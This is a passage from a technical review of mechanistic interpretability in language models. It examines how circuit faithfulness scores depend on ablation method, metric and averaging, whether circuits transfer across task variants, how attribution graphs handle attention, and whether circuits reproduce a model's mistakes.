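Marks and colleagues ablate nodes, so their faithfulness scores measure whether a circuit has the right features, but not whether it includes all the connections between them.

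Scores also depend on whether the test takes token positions into account. If a circuit includes an attention head only at the verb, a position-specific test ablates that head everywhere else, while a test that ignores positions keeps it throughout the sentence. Ignoring positions lowered the score of the indirect object circuit. Miller and colleagues got low scores with a position-specific test of a circuit that completes Python documentation, which suggests that its heads also matter at positions the circuit doesn't list.

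### Logit difference, probability or accuracy

These metrics measure different things. Suppose the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms is 4.0 in the intact model on every sentence, 1.0 in a circuit, and 0 in the fully ablated model, whose choice is therefore random. Probabilities here are calculated over only the two verb forms.

| Metric | Intact model | Circuit | Fully ablated | Faithfulness |
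|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Probability of the correct verb | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1 |

Accuracy doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers the answer, and probability changes little once the model is nearly certain. A circuit that recovers a quarter of that preference can therefore count as perfectly faithful.

### Averaging before or after dividing

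Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the intact model's. Kutsyk and colleagues, in their study of SAE errors, divided for each sentence and then averaged the ratios, which produces extreme values when a denominator is close to zero. If the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.2 and 0.5, the first method gives 1.85/2.05 ≈ 0.90. The second method averages the ratios 0.8 and 5.0, which gives 2.9.

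For the indirect object circuit, averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores, and on a few prompts the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the logit difference. Even without these extremes, scores for the middle half of the prompts could span as much as 50 percentage points. So although the average is 87%, the circuit doesn't match the model on many prompts.

### Circuits found on one variant and scored on another

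A score may also not hold for slightly different inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* with 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The variants of a task differ in wording, difficulty or subject matter. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 other prompts using logit differences and patching.

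They then scored each circuit on related variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower than the target variant's own circuit by more than random variation between samples of test prompts could explain.

| Task | Both directions succeed | One direction succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
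| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one box task, the prompt lists eight objects and asks for one of them. On questions about the last object, Qwen's circuit for the last object scored 0.93, but its circuit for the first object scored only 0.27. On questions about the first object, the last-object circuit scored 1.22 and the first-object circuit scored 0.80.

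Rai and colleagues treat failure in both directions as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms. This evidence varies in strength, because one failure is only a drop from 0.98 to 0.92. A circuit limited to 5% of the edges may also fail because it lacks a few edges that another variant needs, even if the mechanism is mostly the same.

The clearly negative scores came from testing circuits on a different task. In GPT-2, the circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on indirect objects, and in Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task. Some circuits that Rai and colleagues found with a cruder gradient method scored below 0 even on the variant used to find them, so those failures are weak evidence about transfer.

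A mixed dataset can hide such differences. When half the prompts were additions and half were box questions, the circuit found in Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Only 28% of its edges were also in both of the circuits found for each task separately, while 15% were only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit. A good average score on one dataset therefore doesn't show that the model processes all the prompts in it the same way.

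### Different circuits that work equally well

Bayat Makou and colleagues changed less about the input. They kept the copying task the same and varied only how often its words appear in the model's training data. They compared four frequency bands and a control condition, with three separate extractions for each.

In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined edges on average, while circuits from the same band shared 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from the extraction process.

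Edges found in only one band were not specialized for that band either. Adding them to the edges shared by all bands raised accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as it did on their own band. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared edges and the full circuit.

However, whole circuits sometimes transferred better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits from the two low-frequency bands were 92% accurate on high-frequency words, while high-frequency circuits were only 72% accurate on low-frequency words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the low-frequency circuits.

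They also checked that their method can detect real specialization. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. They kept six models in which ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. In these models, components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other rule.

The choice of ablation also affected the conclusions of Bayat Makou and colleagues. With patching, band-specific edges raised accuracy on their own band by 0.02 to 0.03 more than on other bands. They think patching caused this advantage, since it wasn't significant with zero or mean ablation. The evidence for this is weak, because the larger models barely worked under zero ablation, and under mean ablation the advantage was as large as 0.07 in two models but too variable to be significant.

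The two studies are compatible. When Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts, circuits often failed to transfer, but the circuits for completing a repeated sequence, their task most similar to copying, transferred in both directions every time. Together, the results show that comparing edges is a poor substitute for scoring each circuit on the other's data.

### Which conclusions apply to features?

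Both studies used circuits made of attention heads, MLPs and the edges between them. Some of the lessons apply to feature circuits without further tests, because the effects of the metric, the baseline and the order of averaging follow from the formulas, whatever the nodes are.

Zero is an arbitrary value for components such as attention heads, as Li and Subramani point out, but it is the normal inactive state of most features. A feature that has the value 5 on a tenth of the prompts and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. For such a feature, zero ablation may be a more natural choice than mean ablation.

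Other features behave more like K. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studied feature circuits for sentences whose beginning suggests the wrong grammatical structure. Some features in these circuits were active on almost all text, and the paper suggests they could represent a constant bias in the prediction.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, the task that Marks and colleagues used for features. Band-specific edges again helped other bands almost as much as their own (94–99%). With patching, the circuits kept about 90% or more of the models' accuracy on average, but with zero ablation they chose the correct one of two verbs only 33–51% of the time. A circuit for agreement can therefore be very sensitive to the ablation method, but these tests don't show whether a circuit made of features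 would be.

Neither study tested whether feature circuits transfer between variants of a task, or whether repeated extractions find different features that work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues list the second as an open question. The closest evidence on transfer comes from the study of misleading sentences, which found that Gemma-2-2B's circuits for continuing such a sentence and for answering a question about it shared at most 0.2% of their features, but these are different tasks rather than variants of one.

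### What a report of a score has to state

To compare two faithfulness or complement scores, a reader needs to know the following about each:

- the model, the kind of node, and the size of the circuit as a number of nodes or edges
- whether the test ablates nodes or edges, in which layers, at which token positions, and how it treats error nodes
- the replacement value and, for a mean or a patch, which prompts it comes from and how many there are
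- the prompts used to find the circuit and the prompts used to test it
- the metric, the order of averaging and dividing, and the spread across prompts
- the three averages m(M), m(C) and m(∅), or m(M∖C) instead of m(C) for a complement score

With the averages, a reader can recalculate the score with or without a baseline and notice when the denominator is close to zero. Rai and colleagues had to exclude one comparison because its denominator was too small. On the colored-box variant of a box task, Qwen scored almost the same intact as fully ablated, and a circuit from another variant had a faithfulness of 2.49.

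Papers that share a procedure are easier to compare. Arora and colleagues used mean ablation and averaged before dividing in all their experiments, as Marks and colleagues did. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark uses patching and counts edges, so a faithfulness of 0.8 there isn't equivalent to 0.8 for a feature circuit.

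## Does a high score show that the circuit is how the model does the task?

Even when researchers agree on a procedure, a high score shows only that the circuit produces the right outputs under that procedure. Another mechanism could produce the same outputs, so researchers need separate evidence that the model works the way the circuit does.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

An attribution graph matches the model exactly on its own prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a local approximation of a curve, which agrees with the curve at one point but may diverge from it farther away. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how closely the rewritten model's responses to changes match those of the original.

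In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded the effect on later features. They then compared these effects with the influence the graph gives each feature over the others. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean the same order.

Part of this agreement is almost guaranteed. If feature A feeds directly into feature B, changing A changes B's input by a known amount, because the experiment and the graph both hold attention fixed. The informative cases are indirect effects, where A affects C only through B, but the correlation combines these with the direct effects. The correlation also ignores signs, so a feature that suppresses another would count as a success even if the graph showed it as exciting.

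A more demanding test applied the same disturbance to the original and rewritten models at one token and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other, because a cosine of 0.8 gives an error of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 if the predicted and real changes have the same length. Predicting no change would give an error of 1.

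The differences then compounded from layer to layer, so the direction of the predicted change got gradually less accurate and its size could become badly wrong. A better graph score does not guarantee better predictions. Larger dictionaries raise the graph replacement and completeness scores, but they did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs, despite their much lower replacement scores.

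### What constant error terms leave out

The treatment of error terms helps to explain the mismatch. Suppose a transcoder T stands in for one MLP. The rewritten model uses T(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) = MLP(x) − T(x) comes from the undisturbed prompt and stays constant. If a disturbance changes the MLP's input from x to x′, the original model computes MLP(x′), but the rewritten one computes T(x′) + ε(x). The difference is

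MLP(x′) − T(x′) − ε(x) = ε(x′) − ε(x)

The prediction is exact only if the disturbance leaves the error unchanged. Suppose the MLP's output is 10 and the transcoder gives 9, so the error term is 1. A disturbance lowers the MLP's output to 7 but the transcoder's only to 8. With the error term still fixed at 1, the rewritten model predicts 8 + 1 = 9, a drop of 1 when the real drop is 3. The error term supplied only 10% of the original output, yet the prediction misses two thirds of the effect.

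Each such mistake also gives the next layer a wrong input. The rewritten model holds normalization denominators constant, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is why the sizes are so far off. They froze attention in both models, so the test doesn't count any disagreement that changes in attention would cause.

Interventions in the case studies usually had the expected effects, and this is the best reason to think the circuits show how the model does the task. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the features for approximate size mostly unchanged, which is good evidence that the paths are separate.

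But these experiments are coarse. Ameisen and colleagues typically changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the layer where the effect was largest. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the answer, so they had to set them to negative multiples of their original values. Such results are much better evidence for the role of a group of features than for any particular edge, especially one between distant layers.

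### When the main step is attention

Some graphs leave out the most important step. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completed with "Sally". The graph shows features for the earlier "Sally" promoting the answer. The model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but the graph doesn't show this.

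The same thing happens when the model has to choose between 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct.

The error nodes' share of influence does not reflect this omission. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and the graph treats that weight as a fixed part of the edge. The features that determined the weight are not inputs to any node, so leaving them out adds nothing to the error nodes' share. A graph could therefore have a replacement score of 1 and still not explain the choice of "Sally".

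Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to fill this gap. A head scores each pair of tokens by combining the vector at the token that attends, called the query, with the vector at the token it might attend to, called the key. If both vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms with biases or errors

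Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query, bⱼ and vⱼ are those of a feature at the key, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Suppose an "Aunt" feature has activation 2 at the query, a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has activation 3 at "Sally", and their interaction weight is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score for "Sally".

The model computes each attention weight from the scores of all the tokens. Adding 3 to the score for "Sally" makes its weight about 20 times larger relative to any other token's, but if another token's score also rises by 3, the ratio between those two weights stays the same. The method lists the contributions at every token, but researchers still have to look by hand for other tokens whose scores significantly affect the weight.

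Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. Features several layers apart can interact through an enormous number of chains of heads, so they switched from CLTs to SAEs of the residual stream at every layer, which limits each edge to a single attention layer. They tried two other designs, but these accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. With SAEs, however, effects through MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may apply only to the prompt being studied.

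For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had earlier marked "Sally" as following "Aunt". Removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally". The researchers had to change 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, which they attribute to compensation by later heads. When they froze attention in the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. Freezing attention can therefore make a model seem easier to disrupt than it is.

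For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option changed the model's choice to match. How the model computes the feature remains unclear, because error nodes hide the inputs from the question.

In a third example, the model says yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of heads is active when the color matches the fruit and another set when it doesn't, whereas Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to recall the color first and then compare. The features on "banana" that feed these heads differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the answers. The difference is in which heads carry the information, and an ordinary attribution graph doesn't show this because it adds all the heads together.

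Other groups are also trying to explain attention:

- *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with a much larger set of simple heads, only a few of which are active on each token.
- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for the features that determine attention without training a dictionary.
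- *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) breaks attention scores into a few components taken from the heads' own weights. In Pythia, these breakdowns generally became sparser during training.

Freezing attention remains common, however. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), which uses the circuit-tracer library, does it, and so does *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image generator. Even *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), which trains models to have simpler attention, freezes it when building attribution graphs.

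### Circuits that vary within a task or overlap between tasks

A circuit that explains a task should recur across examples of that task, and removing it should hurt the model's performance on that task more than on others. Li and Subramani tested both properties on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colors in a passage, and easy and hard science questions. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

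Li and Subramani define a task's circuit as the set of nodes that appear in at least half of the single-example circuits. They set these nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a control, they removed a random set of the same size and composition from outside the circuit. Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy. For example, if accuracy is 90% for the intact model, 72% without the control set and 27% without the circuit, necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5.

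The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is removed.

| Nodes | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLPs | Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Attention heads and MLPs | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
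| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

With integrated gradients, circuits of heads and MLPs easily beat the random control, but ablating them damaged other tasks about as much as their own. Beating a random control therefore does not show that a circuit is specific to a task. Neuron circuits were much more specific, even though they varied so much between examples. Mean ablation gave similar results.

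The ranking method also strongly affected which nodes were in a circuit. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, those found with integrated gradients for different tasks shared 56% of their combined nodes on average. For the same task, the circuit found with integrated gradients and the one found with RelP shared only 23%.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with SAE features in Gemma-2-2B. They used one residual-stream SAE for each of the 26 layers, calculated the error terms on the original prompt, and held them fixed while removing features. The average circuit had 226 features, compared with 2,242 neurons.

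| Gemma-2-2B | Heads and MLPs | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task | 91–100% | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits were a tenth the size of neuron circuits, but they were no more specific and only slightly more consistent. Most of the gain in consistency came from the addition task. The difference in size is partly due to the choice of nodes, since one residual-stream feature can combine the work of many neurons and attention heads. Larger SAEs did not make the circuits more consistent on the three tasks tested.

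In the task of identifying indirect objects, removing the 256 features that recurred across examples left accuracy at 1.00, but removing the top 10% of features chosen separately for each example lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. A drop of 12 nats makes the name about 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next.

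A weakness of this comparison is that the separate sets were much larger. Each example had between about 10,700 and 31,100 candidate features, so the top 10% contained at least 1,000. Removing that many may lower accuracy for other reasons. The fixed error terms could also have helped the model keep its accuracy when it lost the shared features, though they did not prevent the large drop when it lost each example's own features.

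The features in a circuit can vary between examples even if the mechanism does not. A feature for "Mary" and a feature for "John" are different nodes, but they could do the same job in the same algorithm. Grouping features by role might reveal a consistent circuit that a list of individual features does not.

Overlap between tasks may also be real. Li and Subramani point out that models may reuse general-purpose parts, which could help them generalize. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLPs and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. Such components can be necessary for a task without explaining anything distinctive about it.

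### Different circuits with equally good scores

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same task equally well. Their units are edges between attention heads and MLPs, not features, and their main results are for GPT-2 small. They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that can do the task on its own and whose removal destroys performance. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits.

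Two of the circuits for identifying indirect objects had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both chose the correct name over the other name 100% of the time when every other edge was set to zero. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, close to guessing. But they shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of their combined total. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. Only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits for the task. The eight other tasks gave similar results, with pairs of circuits sharing 5–11% of their edges.

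Many different circuits can score high, partly because accuracy is a lenient criterion. Suppose 100 edges each add 0.1 to the logit difference, and a circuit needs a total of 2.0 to give the right answer reliably. Any 20 of these edges are enough, and there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20. Chen, Jin and colleagues prove a more general version of this argument.

They also found a circuit with only three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, then to one attention head, then to the output. It was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

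Wang and colleagues had identified the head in this circuit as one that lowers the logits of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information that could direct its attention, so it probably attends to all tokens about equally. The wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the correct name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's logit more. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets the answer by counting names, while the same head in the intact model works against the correct answer.

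A stricter target makes circuits more alike. When another search method optimized only for the correct answer, the least similar pair of circuits for this task shared 6.4% of their combined edges. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from using a looser target, but even the stricter target did not produce a unique circuit.

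Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that the different circuits are all active in the normal model, so they aren't merely backups. But running each circuit with everything else set to zero tests what its edges can do alone, and the result is weaker evidence of how much the intact model relies on them. The researchers still consider such circuits meaningful, but only as one of many possible accounts of a task.

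### Matching the answers but not the mistakes

A circuit that explains a model's behavior should also make the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for prompts that the model gets right and wrong. Their units are attention heads and edges between components, again not features. These are their results for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small under mean ablation:

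| How the circuit was found | Faithfulness | Same answer when the model is right | Same answer when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Deleting edges one at a time | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Learned mask over edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The hand-built circuit has nearly perfect faithfulness but reproduces fewer than one in six of the model's mistakes. These misses barely affect an average score, because the model was wrong on only 884 of 100,000 prompts. The circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always gave the correct name would agree on 99.1% without explaining anything about the model.

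A circuit can reproduce a model's mistakes less well than its correct answers even when mistakes are common. On hard science questions, Gemma-2-2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit. A circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80% of the model's correct answers but only 54% of its wrong ones.

Some mistakes may be hard to reproduce because they are close calls, where a small change to the logits reverses the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with correct answers that were equally close. For Llama-3.1 8B on the hard science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80% of all correct answers, 55% of mistakes, and only 47% of the close correct answers. Close calls can therefore account for the gap between correct answers and mistakes in that test. In every test on indirect objects, however, a gap remained even when the answers were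 equally close.

Missing parts of the mechanism account for much of that gap. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted attention heads that would help the hand-built circuit reproduce the model's mistakes, and added heads at 63 head-and-position combinations. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of mistakes the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of reproduced mistakes to at most 41.3%, and shifting the hand-built circuit's output toward the wrong name by a constant amount raised it to 20.4%.

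Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. For the 137 mistakes that the larger circuit newly reproduced, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information these heads took from the object, such as "bone", with the information they would take from "snack". This corrected the name in 107 cases. The original circuit left out this influence because a circuit can identify the recipient correctly without it.
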